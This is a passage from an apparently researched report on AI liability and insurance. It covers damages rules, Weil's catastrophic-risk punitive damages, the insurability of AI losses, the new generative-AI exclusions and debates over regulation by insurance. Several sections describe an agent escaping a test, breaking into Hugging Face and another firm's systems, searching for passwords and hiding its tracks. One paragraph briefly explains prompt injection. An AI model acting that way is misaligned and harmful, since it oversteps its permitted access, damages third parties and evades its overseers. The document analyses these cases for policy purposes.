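Anthropic came close to this problem in 2025, when a judge allowed authors to sue as a group over pirated books it had used. Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit* put the maximum damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic had raised about $17 billion, much of it as cloud computing credits. Judges often cut such awards heavily, so the maximum was unlikely. The company settled for $1.5 billion, and according to Sellers its insurance did not cover the full amount. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* reports that Anthropic still listed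 $1.2 billion of the settlement as a liability in June 2026.

By then Anthropic was much richer, with about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Investors valued the company at around $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. Its owners would lose that value in a bankruptcy, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful than the cash alone does. A small application builder has far less to lose, though its product may reach just as many people. Some of the catastrophes that AI researchers worry about could cost more than $1.5 trillion, and Anthropic's shares would be worth much less after one.

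### Hidden and irreversible harm

Transfer protects poorly against harm that nobody notices. A victim has to discover the harm, connect it to an AI system and prove the case before an indemnity or a court can shift the loss. Moffatt noticed the chatbot's error because Air Canada refused the refund. If the chatbot had wrongly said that no reduced fare existed, a traveller might have paid full price and never complained.

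If harm takes a long time to detect, a claim can also expire before the victim knows about it. Under the revised EU directive, victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. But their rights normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

Transferring risk can't undo irreversible harm either. Defenders of liability reply that the threat of damages is most useful before any harm occurs, because a company that expects to pay for deaths has a reason to prevent them. This is a good answer when the harm is obvious, but a weaker one when it is hidden, because a company won't expect to pay for failures it thinks nobody will discover.

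A court could compensate for the missed cases by raising the damages in those that do come to light. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell recommend dividing the harm by $q$, the chance that the injurer has to pay for it. If a failure does $1 million of harm and victims win compensation one time in ten, the award should be $10 million. The company then expects to pay

$$q \times \frac{D}{q} = D$$

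or $1 million for each failure, as if every victim had sued successfully.

Estimating $q$ is difficult because the number of undetected failures is unknown. If the company has only $4 million, it can't pay the $10 million award, and its expected payment falls to $400,000 per failure. If $q$ is zero, no award is large enough, because no case reaches court.

These incentives also depend on who ultimately pays. A developer whose customers indemnify it for every claim has less reason to make its model safe, even if the victims receive full compensation. Insurance can also weaken this incentive.

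### Weil's proposal for uninsurable risk

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be so great that no court could make the developer pay for it, either because the developer would run out of money or because the courts might no longer function. Ordinary damages give a developer no reason to prevent harm beyond what it could be made to pay for.

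Weil proposes charging for that risk earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages that reflect the risk of that catastrophe. Weil would not require proof of malice or recklessness, which American courts usually demand for punitive damages. He would also hold developers of advanced AI strictly liable by treating its development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives.

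Suppose a system has a one in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. It also has a 10% chance of a smaller accident of the same kind, which would cost $50 million. Ordinary damages for the smaller accident add only $5 million to the developer's expected costs. To make the developer bear the other $1 billion, a court would have to add

$$\frac{\$1\ \text{billion}}{0.10} = \$10\ \text{billion}$$

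when the smaller accident happens. The developer would then expect to pay for the catastrophe before it occurs, and could save money by making it less likely. It could choose the method itself, which is an advantage when regulators know less about the system than the developer does.

The award depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. The punitive damages should be $100 billion if that probability is one in 1,000, but $1 billion if it is one in 100,000. Experts' estimates of many AI risks differ by at least this factor of 100.

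American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would be lawful, and the award in this example is 200 times the ordinary damages. An earlier decision, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), gives Weil some support, because the Court considered the harm the defendant's conduct could have caused as well as the harm it did cause. Legislation could change the ordinary rules on punitive damages but not the constitutional limit.

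Most developers couldn't pay $10 billion either, so the judgment-proof problem recurs at an earlier stage. Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance partly for this reason, with more cover required for more dangerous systems.

The proposal works best when small accidents and catastrophes have the same cause. The intrusion into Hugging Face would be a natural candidate, since the direct damage was limited but agents that break out of a test could do much more harm elsewhere. A developer could respond by making its agents less likely to escape, which would reduce both risks. But it could also save money by preventing only the accidents that would reach a court, or by hiding accidents. And if the first serious failure of some kind is the catastrophe, there will have been no earlier case in which a court could charge the developer for the risk.

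## What insurance can and cannot cover

Weil's proposal to make developers buy liability insurance works only if insurers will sell it. Insurers already cover some AI losses, but many can now exclude others, and nobody sells enough coverage for the largest losses.

### How insurance works

An insurer pools the risks of many customers. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. No firm knows whether it will have a loss, but about 100 of them will, so an insurer that covers them all can expect to pay about $100 million. A premium of $10,000 from each firm would just cover this. The real premium would be higher, perhaps $13,000, because the insurer also must pay its staff, make a profit and build up reserves for bad years. Most firms will pay in more than they get back, but each swaps a possible loss of $1 million for a known yearly cost.

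An insurer rarely pays all of a loss. The customer bears the first part of each loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. If a firm with a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit loses $3 million, the insurer pays $1 million and the firm bears the other $2 million. A sublimit is a lower maximum for one kind of loss. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from the policy, usually through an endorsement, a page that amends the standard wording.

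Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance. Another company takes a share of the premiums and pays part of the claims, such as the part of a year's total between $150 million and $500 million. Reinsurers cover insurers in many countries, so a hurricane in one place affects only a small part of their business.

### Which losses are insurable

In 1982 Berliner set out eight criteria for an insurable risk. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, reduced them to six and applied them to AI. Four of the six concern the loss itself:

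| The loss should be | An AI loss that fits | An AI loss that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | An agent pays the wrong supplier | A firm knowingly exaggerates what its AI can do |
| Measurable | A model misreads invoices at a rate the insurer can test | A new kind of agent does something nobody has seen before |
| Bounded | A shop refunds customers who got a wrong price | Developers lose control of a very powerful system |
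| Largely independent of other losses | One firm sets up its agent badly | A faulty update reaches every firm that uses a model |

The other two are that customers can afford the premium and that being insured doesn't tempt them to cause or permit the loss.

Some AI losses are only weakly accidental. An agent that can read private data, read material from strangers and send messages out is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a stranger hides instructions in that material. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination of abilities the "lethal trifecta". Leung and colleagues argue that a firm should remove one of the three abilities before anyone considers insuring the agent, because the loss follows from how the firm set it up.

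Risk is easiest to measure when an insurer can test the system. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold aiSure, which backs developers' guarantees to customers about how their models will perform. But testing a model's error rate doesn't show how much each error will cost, and the newer AI insurance products have little claims history from which to estimate it. Leung and colleagues found no published claims record for any of the dedicated AI products they studied. By the rule of three, an insurer that has covered 300 firms for a year without a claim can say only that the yearly claim rate is probably below 1%. For a loss of $1 million, the fair premium could be anywhere from almost nothing to $10,000.

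The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance research body, identified the size of the largest possible loss as one of the main obstacles to insuring generative AI. Insurers can solve this by capping what they pay, but the customer then bears the rest of the loss.

The association's survey also found some evidence of adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Firms that used generative AI heavily, or had already had a serious incident with it, showed more interest in cover. Suppose half the firms in a market are careful and have a 0.5% chance of a $1 million loss, while the other half are careless and have a 1.5% chance. A premium of $10,000 covers the average expected loss, but the careful firms expect to lose only $5,000 and may not buy. If they leave, the insurer has to charge the others $15,000. Inspecting customers before setting a price reduces the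 problem, provided the insurer can use the inspection to tell careful firms from careless ones.

Leung and colleagues rate false answers from language models (hallucinations) as meeting all six criteria. That rating seems too generous on independence. Two firms using the same model can suffer separate losses from separate wrong answers, but a faulty update could raise the error rate for both on the same day.

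### Why incident counts don't give a price

Insurers price fire cover from decades of records of how many buildings they insured, how many burned and what each fire cost. No comparable records exist for AI. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits in *Understanding AI risk* (2026), summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Reported cases grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year, depending on the database. At those rates, the count doubles about every 17 to 32 months.

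Eling cautions against reading these figures as actuarial loss estimates. They also reflect reporting habits, the spread of AI and changes in what each database includes. For example, if reports rise by 50% while the number of AI users doubles, reports per user fall by 25%. The counts also weight every case equally, so a fake photograph and a $100 million lawsuit would each add one to the total.

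Hidden failures also distort the counts. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 public incidents that recorded none caused by model drift, the loss of accuracy as real cases change. Seven insurance products covered drift, but only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent type of incident. Insurers may be covering a rare problem, or drift may go unreported because it is easy to miss. The incident count isn't enough to tell which.

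Eling found that in the OECD's database, the rate of physical harm was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. This could be useful to an insurer, but it doesn't prove that supervision halves the risk, because firms may use unsupervised systems for different tasks, such as driving.

Eling considers some AI losses insurable, including operational errors with a clear cause and a limited cost. He is more doubtful that insurance can cover failures that affect many organisations at once, losses for which nobody is clearly responsible, and extreme events with little history. For pricing, he recommends keeping cover narrow, setting low limits and using scenarios.

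### When many customers claim at once

Pooling works because bad luck for some customers is balanced by good luck for others. If $n$ firms each have a probability $p$ of a claim of size $c$, and the correlation between any two firms' claims is $\rho$, the standard deviation of the yearly total is

$$\sigma = c\,\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]}$$

For the 10,000 firms above, total claims average $100 million a year, whatever the correlation between them. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about $10 million, so an insurer with $130 million could pay them all in almost any year. If the correlation is 0.1, the standard deviation is about $315 million.

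Adding customers doesn't solve the problem:

| Number of policies | Standard deviation as a share of average claims, if independent | The same, with a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 328% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 315% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 315% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 can produce a very large loss in a rare year. Suppose that 0.68% of firms make a claim in 99 years out of 100, and that a flaw in a shared model raises this to 32.3% in the remaining year. These figures give the same average and a correlation of 0.1. The insurer pays about $68 million in a normal year, which leaves it a good profit, and about $3.2 billion in the bad year. It has an 82% chance of going 20 years without a bad year, so a long profitable record wouldn't show that the premium was high enough.

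To survive the bad year, the insurer would need about $3.1 billion beyond its normal income. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, each premium would rise by about $25,000, on top of the $10,000 for expected claims. Many firms would refuse to pay so much. The insurer could instead cut the limit to $100,000, which would reduce its claims in the bad year to about $323 million but leave each affected firm with most of its loss.

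Insurers cover hurricanes, which damage many buildings at once, by limiting how many houses they insure on one coast and balancing them with houses elsewhere. *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry* (Si, 2026) points out that spreading customers across countries and industries doesn't help if they all run functionally identical AI systems. Reinsurance has the same weakness, because a reinsurer that covers twenty insurers could receive twenty sets of claims for the same flaw.

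An insurer could ask customers which models they use and cap its total exposure to each one, though many buyers don't know which model a product uses. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that covers an insurer's combined losses from one model's failure. According to the Financial Times, which they cite, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company. He thinks it is much harder to price the risk of an AI provider making a mistake that affects many customers.

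### The new exclusions

Most insured AI risk falls under policies that neither explicitly cover AI losses nor exclude them, which insurers call "silent" cover. Aon puts the share at more than 90%, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. Silent cover can be generous, but the customer learns whether it applies only after a loss, when the insurer has an incentive to deny the claim.

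In January 2026, three optional exclusions for generative AI came into effect in the United States. They come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers. They amend commercial general liability policies, which mainly cover a business when it injures other people or damages their property. Verisk's description, which Insurance Journal (2026) reproduces, gives their scope:

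| Form | Harm excluded if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the separate cover for products and completed work |

The words "arising out of" can make an AI exclusion broad. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one cost estimate and does everything else by hand. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

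W. R. Berkley, another insurer, went further with an "absolute" exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary policies. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes its definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" and could include a spam filter. Policyholder Pulse, which advises insurance customers, argues that courts read exclusions narrowly and won't let one cancel nearly everything a policy promises. These are established arguments, but no court had issued a leading decision on the AI exclusions when Insurance Journal reported on them in July.

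Nobody has published a reliable count of the insurers that use generative AI exclusions. Trades Coverage, a firm that sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 records of these exclusions in state filings up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Rosanes reports that these are state-level records, so an insurer that files in 40 states may account for 40 of them. The count also leaves out insurers that operate outside the standard state filing system.

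A filing gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion, but the insurer may never add it to a policy. AIG told the Journal that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The filings are therefore good evidence that insurers want the option, but they don't reliably show how many customers have lost cover.

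Insurers and brokers also disagree about excluding AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere. Marsh has an interest in this, since its clients want broad cover. Lam argues, in reply to such criticism, that an underwriter who can't exclude a risk may refuse the customer altogether. Verisk is considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents.

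### Policies that name AI

Other insurers have written AI into their policies. According to Leung and colleagues, AXA XL added a generative AI endorsement to its cyber policy in October 2024, and Coalition put AI into its basic cyber policy in 2025. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Beazley has confirmed its cyber and technology policies cover AI-driven attacks. These endorsements prevent an insurer from rejecting a claim just because the attacker used AI, but they don't necessarily cover mistakes made by a customer's own AI.

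Dedicated products do more for such mistakes, within modest limits:

| Seller | What the policy covers | Highest limit made public |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by AI models | $50 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Failures of AI agents, including false answers and leaked data | $50 million |
| Armilla | Model errors and agent failures | $25 million |
| Cowbell, from 1 January 2027 | Losses from AI agents at small and medium-sized US businesses | None |

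Cowbell's policy applies when there is an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority or acting without a required approval. According to National Law Review, it can cover misdirected payments, the cost of correcting faulty output, runaway usage charges and claims by other people. A bookkeeping agent's payments to the wrong accounts would fit this policy much better than a policy written to cover hacking.

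Bloomberg Law warns that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, so a firm could lose its cover mid-policy when its supplier switches to a new version. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which on a strict reading could exclude most language models.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the combinations on which an insurer had taken a visible position, 52.7% were covered, 27.5% were silent and 19.7% were excluded. These percentages measure something different from Aon's less encouraging figure, since they give a start-up's policy with few customers the same weight as a type of policy that thousands of firms hold. The researchers relied on public materials, including marketing, and call the covered share an upper bound.

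### A rogue agent's break-in, policy by policy

Suppose a software company is testing an agent, and the agent breaks into a booking firm's systems, copies customer records and shuts the service for three days. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a London law firm, works through a similar loss using the Hugging Face intrusion. Both companies probably hold several policies:

| Policy | The booking firm | The software company |
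|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Probably covers the investigation, data recovery and lost income | May not cover an attack on somebody else |
| Professional (errors and omissions) | May cover customers' claims that the firm was careless | Needs a wrongful act by the company |
| General liability | Little use, because nobody is hurt and no physical property is damaged | May cover some claims by strangers, unless an AI exclusion applies |
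| Directors and officers | May cover claims that directors neglected security | May cover claims that directors failed to control the agent |

The booking firm is better placed. Stewarts explains that typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access regardless of who or what is responsible, and that few insurers have added AI exclusions that would change this. But an AI exclusion in another type of policy could hurt a victim that uses no AI. The Berkley wording, as National Law Review quotes it, applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity". If shareholders sue the booking firm's directors over weak security, an insurer with that wording might argue that the claim arises out of the software company's agent.

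The software company's cyber policy mainly protects its own systems. Stewarts says the policy may cover liability for the attack if it includes "system failure" and the event meets the policy's definition of that term. Meeting the definition is hard to show when the agent worked as built but acted in somebody else's network.

The company's professional policy generally pays only if someone claims that the company did something wrong, such as failing to take reasonable steps to contain the agent. Showing that the agent "went rogue" is unlikely to be enough. If the company's staff ignored an alert, as OpenAI's did on 27 June, the victim can more easily allege a wrongful act. But the alert may also help the insurer argue that the company expected the harm, and insurers generally don't cover harm that a customer expects or intends.

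Many policies also exclude deliberate acts. An agent that searches for passwords and hides its tracks appears to act deliberately, although nobody at the company wanted it to. Stewarts suggests companies start from the position that intent is a human state of mind, so an agent's conduct isn't the company's intentional wrongdoing. Courts may instead examine what staff told the agent to do and how closely they watched it.

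Standard American general liability policies also don't treat electronic data as tangible property, so deleting or copying files usually isn't property damage. Neither company's directors' policy will pay for the break-in itself, because it covers claims against the people in charge.

How many events the losses count as can matter as much as the policy's wording. Suppose an agent makes 40 break-ins costing $200,000 each, and the victim's policy has a $250,000 deductible and a $10 million limit for each event. If the break-ins count as one event, the insurer pays $7.75 million. If they count as 40, it pays nothing, because each loss is smaller than the deductible. With two break-ins costing $8 million each, the victim does better if they count as separate events, receiving $15.5 million instead of $10 million, unless the policy also has a lower annual limit.

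The booking firm's customers may lose business while the service is down. Their insurers will pay only if the customers bought contingent business interruption cover and its wording includes this kind of failure. This cover applies when a supplier fails.

Each claim also needs evidence. Hinton reports on a study in which AXA XL and the security firm S-RM warn that ordinary computer logs may not show why an AI system acted as it did. A company that keeps no record of prompts, responses or the agent's use of tools may be unable to prove which policy applies. In the study, AXA XL describes four kinds of AI loss but does not say which policy would pay for each.

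Insurance coverage can change when a firm removes human review of an AI system's output. National Law Review gives the example of an AI scribe that invents a line in a patient's notes. If a doctor reads the notes and misses the error, the patient has an ordinary malpractice claim. If the software turns the note into a prescription by itself, the insurer may dispute whether anyone provided a professional service.

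### Losses discovered late

Whether an insurer pays can depend on when a failure comes to light. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy period, even if the victim claims years later. A claims-made policy covers claims first made during the policy period, usually only for mistakes made after a retroactive date stated in the policy. General liability policies are mostly occurrence policies, while professional and directors' policies are mostly claims-made. Cyber policies often cover the policyholder's own losses based on when it discovers them.

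Suppose an AI system at a clinic recommends wrong doses in 2025, and the injured patients find out and sue in 2028. The clinic's insurance policy had no AI exclusion in 2025, but its insurer added one in 2027.

| Type of policy | Which year's policy applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 2025 | Covered, because the exclusion came later |
| Claims-made, with the exclusion | 2028 | Not covered |
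| Claims-made, with AI cover and a retroactive date in 2024 | 2028 | Covered |
| Claims-made, with AI cover and a retroactive date in 2027 | 2028 | Not covered |

A firm with claims-made cover can be insured when it makes a mistake but have no cover when the claim arrives. Many claims-made policies let the firm report a problem before anyone sues, so that the current policy applies to later claims, but this helps only if the firm knows about the problem. An extended reporting period gives victims more time to claim after a policy ends, usually for an extra premium.

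Even a short delay in discovering a failure can matter. If a policy renews once a year and failures happen at random times, a failure that stays hidden for 84 days, as the Medicare breach did from the agency's staff, has a 23% chance of remaining hidden past a renewal date. A failure hidden for a year or more is certain to do so. Insurers also add new exclusions at renewal.

Occurrence policies protect customers better against hidden harm, and Policyholder Pulse advises firms facing AI claims to check their old ones. It adds that customers can cite the new exclusions as evidence that older policies didn't exclude AI claims, since insurers would hardly need an exclusion in 2026 if their 2023 policies already had that effect. An insurer could answer that it only made an existing rule clearer. Insurers may receive claims on a 2025 occurrence policy in the 2040s, which gives them a reason to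 exclude technologies whose harms may be slow to appear. ISO wrote CG 40 47 for both types of general liability policy, so choosing an occurrence policy doesn't avoid it.

### Losses too large for the market

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, told investors in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole industry. It also said that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all" (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

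Insurers and brokers describe the same shortage. George Lewin-Smith, the head of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer, the head of Marsh's insurance brokerage, said there was too little capacity to cover every risk created by the AI boom, though he expected this to change.

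Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is 30 times the highest limit in the table of dedicated products. Anthropic paid $300 million of it in 2025, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to NDTV Profit. Some authors and publishers opted out and sued separately, and music publishers and Canadian news companies have their own cases. Anthropic disputes the unresolved claims.

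In October 2025, OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to pay for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times. Using investors' money this way is retention, even when companies call it self-insurance. If a developer with $300 million of cover caused $10 billion of harm, its insurers would pay 3%. The developer would owe the other $9.7 billion, and the victims would bear whatever it couldn't pay unless a government stepped in.

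## Whether insurance makes AI safer

An insurer's payment helps victims after an accident but doesn't prevent it. Some legal scholars argue that insurance can also make accidents rarer, an idea they call regulation by insurance.

Whether insurance makes AI safer depends on how much care firms would take without it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the term "net regulatory effect" for cases where insurance brings firms closer to the right level of care than liability law, markets and self-interest would on their own. Insurance must do this despite moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss.

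Cristian Trout has a stake in whether insurance makes AI safer because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative funded his research, and he states in the paper that AIUC did not.

### How insurance changes a firm's choices

Suppose a firm has a 2% chance each year of causing a $50 million accident, and could halve that chance by spending $300,000 a year on better testing. The testing prevents $500,000 of harm a year on average, so it is worth the money. But the firm will pay for the testing only if it would otherwise have to pay for enough of that harm itself.

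| The firm's situation | Yearly saving to the firm | Does it pay for testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, and able to pay $50 million | $500,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, with only $10 million in assets | $100,000 | No |
| Fully insured, at a premium that ignores testing | $0 | No |
| Insured at the same flat premium, but bears 20% of any loss | $100,000 | No |
| Fully insured, at a premium that reflects the risk | $500,000 | Yes |

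A policy with a flat premium makes the rich firm more dangerous, because the firm stops testing once it is insured. The same policy doesn't change the behaviour of the poorer firm, which wasn't testing anyway. A policy priced by risk makes the poorer firm safer, but that firm expects to lose only $200,000 a year without insurance, so it won't pay a $1 million premium unless it is required to.

Supporters and sceptics of regulation by insurance can therefore both be right, but about different firms. For AI, they disagree mainly about how far developers' incentives already fall short and whether insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones.

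### What insurers can do, and why they may not

Insurers have several ways to make their customers more careful, and each has an obstacle:

| Means | Example for AI | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing by risk | A discount for a developer whose agents stay within their permissions | The insurer can't tell which developer is safer |
| Deductible | The developer pays the first $10 million of each loss | A rival insurer offers a smaller deductible |
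| Condition of cover | Agents may not have access to backups | Nobody knows which safeguards work best |
| Audit | Engineers test whether staff can shut every copy down | The audit costs too much for the size of the policy |
| Safety research | The insurer pays for better monitoring tools | Rival insurers benefit without paying |

A $50,000 audit costs 5% of a $1 million premium but ten times a $5,000 premium, so insurers give most of their attention to large customers. People in the industry told Trout that insurers examine policies with limits above about $100 million especially closely.

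Insurers sometimes change their customers' behaviour. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than other drivers, and then became 30% safer. But another study he cites found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance.

Insurers have less reason to help make AI safer when losses are rare. If a disaster happens about once a century, an insurer can charge too little for decades and win customers from more careful rivals. The managers who set the price may have retired before the claims arrive.

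Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are two of the leading sceptics, and Trout discusses their objections at length. They point out that an insurer that pays to make its customers safer may lose them to a rival, which can charge them less because they are now safer. They also object to treating a deductible as a benefit of insurance, since it keeps customers careful only by leaving part of the loss uninsured. On this view, most of what insurers do about safety offsets harm that insurance itself caused. Trout accepts part of the point about deductibles, but replies that even a small one can greatly affect behaviour.

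### Trout's two-step framework

Trout first looks for existing reasons that firms are less careful than they should be, because insurance can improve incentives only if they are flawed. He then considers whether insurers are able and willing to correct those flaws.

People often underinvest in safety because some of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a fireproof roof costs $1,000 and saves its owner $600 in expected damage and the neighbours another $900. The owner won't buy it, but a company that insures the whole street has a reason to pay for it.

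Trout finds that insurance has the most room to improve safety in large, rare accidents that harm strangers. Customers can push a company to make its product safer, even without a lawsuit, by not buying it if it seems dangerous, but strangers don't have that influence. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance for small, frequent pollution had a weak effect at best and sometimes increased harm, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced it.

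Several of these flaws affect frontier AI developers, which build the most capable models. They race for market share, and rivals can copy the results of their safety research without paying for it. One company's disaster could ruin the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did in nuclear power. A developer may also be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it causes, or it may expect the government to rescue it. Young companies with confident founders tend to underestimate the risk of disasters they have never experienced. Some of these flaws weaken others. Trout concedes that a developer that expects a public backlash after a disaster has less reason to expect a rescue.

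The second step depends on the customers, the risk, the insurer and the market. Insurers do most to prevent losses when they have a few large customers and would lose heavily from a catastrophe. Specialised insurers are better at preventing losses than general ones, and mutuals, which their customers own, have the best record. An insurer with little competition keeps more of the benefit from its safety research.

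Trout's finding that insurers do badly with harm that takes years to appear counts against relying on insurance for AI. People breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the most expensive lawsuits came decades later, too late for higher premiums to change anyone's behaviour. AI failures that stay hidden would cause the same problem.

The other finding is that an insurer covering the whole industry can save money by keeping safety standards low if firms are liable only for negligence. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than it should have, and courts often judge this by what the rest of the industry does. Research that raised the industry's standards would therefore expose more of the insurer's customers to claims. For this reason, Trout prefers strict liability, which applies even to careful firms. His case for a single specialised insurer is much weaker without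 that change in the law.

### A narrow mandate

Trout concludes that a law requiring insurance could make frontier AI safer, but only with the right design. He compares two versions:

| | The version he rejects | The version he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and the firms that use their models | The few developers at the frontier |
| Which harms it covers | A wide range, with many exclusions | Named catastrophes that the insurer can't exclude |
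| Size of the policy | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may sell it | Any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Financially strong insurers independent of the developer |

The rule about subsidiaries matters because large companies often own a "captive", an insurance company that insures only its parent. A captive has little reason to challenge its owner, and the money at risk stays within the same group. If the law allowed captives, the richest developers would use them, and smaller ones would struggle to find cover.

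The market probably wouldn't supply the larger policy by itself. Insurers told Trout that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the limit a year. He expects the market to fail above $500 million. Even if $2 billion of cover were available at 10%, it would cost $200 million a year, which Anthropic could afford but a new competitor might not.

Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government could threaten to make insurers create a joint pool, which would probably charge more than a mutual. Either body would be close to a monopoly, and would have to study catastrophes in advance because waiting for claims would be too risky.

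Compulsory insurance also depends on liability, because a developer that owes victims nothing has no liability to insure. The Institute for Law & AI argues in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance alone is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they cause.

### The lessons of cyber insurance

The strongest evidence against regulation by insurance comes from cyber insurance. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked and reward customers for using them. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), the market grew but did little to improve security.

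Cyber insurers had poor data because firms had hidden many attacks. Attackers also changed their methods, which made old data a poor guide. To assess a customer, most insurers sent a long questionnaire instead of testing its systems. A firm could truthfully answer that it required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers then set premiums by revenue and industry, so a firm that improved its security paid about the same as before.

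*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a worse problem. A liability insurer can save money by reducing claims instead of harm. After a hack, cyber insurers often bring in lawyers, who may discourage investigators from recording which safeguards failed in case the victims' lawyers obtain the records. This improves the customer's legal position, but neither the customer nor the insurer learns how to prevent the next attack.

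Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to recur with AI, and some to be harder to solve. Insurers have few experts who can examine a model, and even developers disagree about which safeguards work. A victim may never learn that AI played a part in an attack. They make an exception for driverless cars, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to provide good data.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved, and that they now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and broadly agree on requiring safeguards such as multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. But adopting one safeguard doesn't show that insured firms suffer less harm. A better test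 would compare break-ins at insured firms with those at similar uninsured firms.

Trout's other reply is that crude prices still have some effect. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $100 a year for every agent in use. A developer with 10,000 agents pays $1 million. It gets no discount for making them safer, but it has a reason to run fewer. This would help if developers are deploying agents too quickly, but the charge would discourage safe agents as much as dangerous ones. At a large enough scale, the charge might also be too small to matter beside the revenue from each agent.

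The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both want developers to report incidents, because insurers and regulators cannot learn from failures they don't hear about. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require reports, audits and tests now instead of waiting for insurers to do it. Trout sees insurers as an addition to such rules, and acknowledges that private oversight could leave governments with less expertise of their own.

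### Nuclear power and terrorism

Supporters rely most on the example of nuclear power. In the industry's early years, American utilities largely refused to build commercial reactors without affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which settled who was liable for an accident, required operators to buy insurance and promised government support above the limit of private cover. Insurers formed a joint pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more to insure those that do badly.

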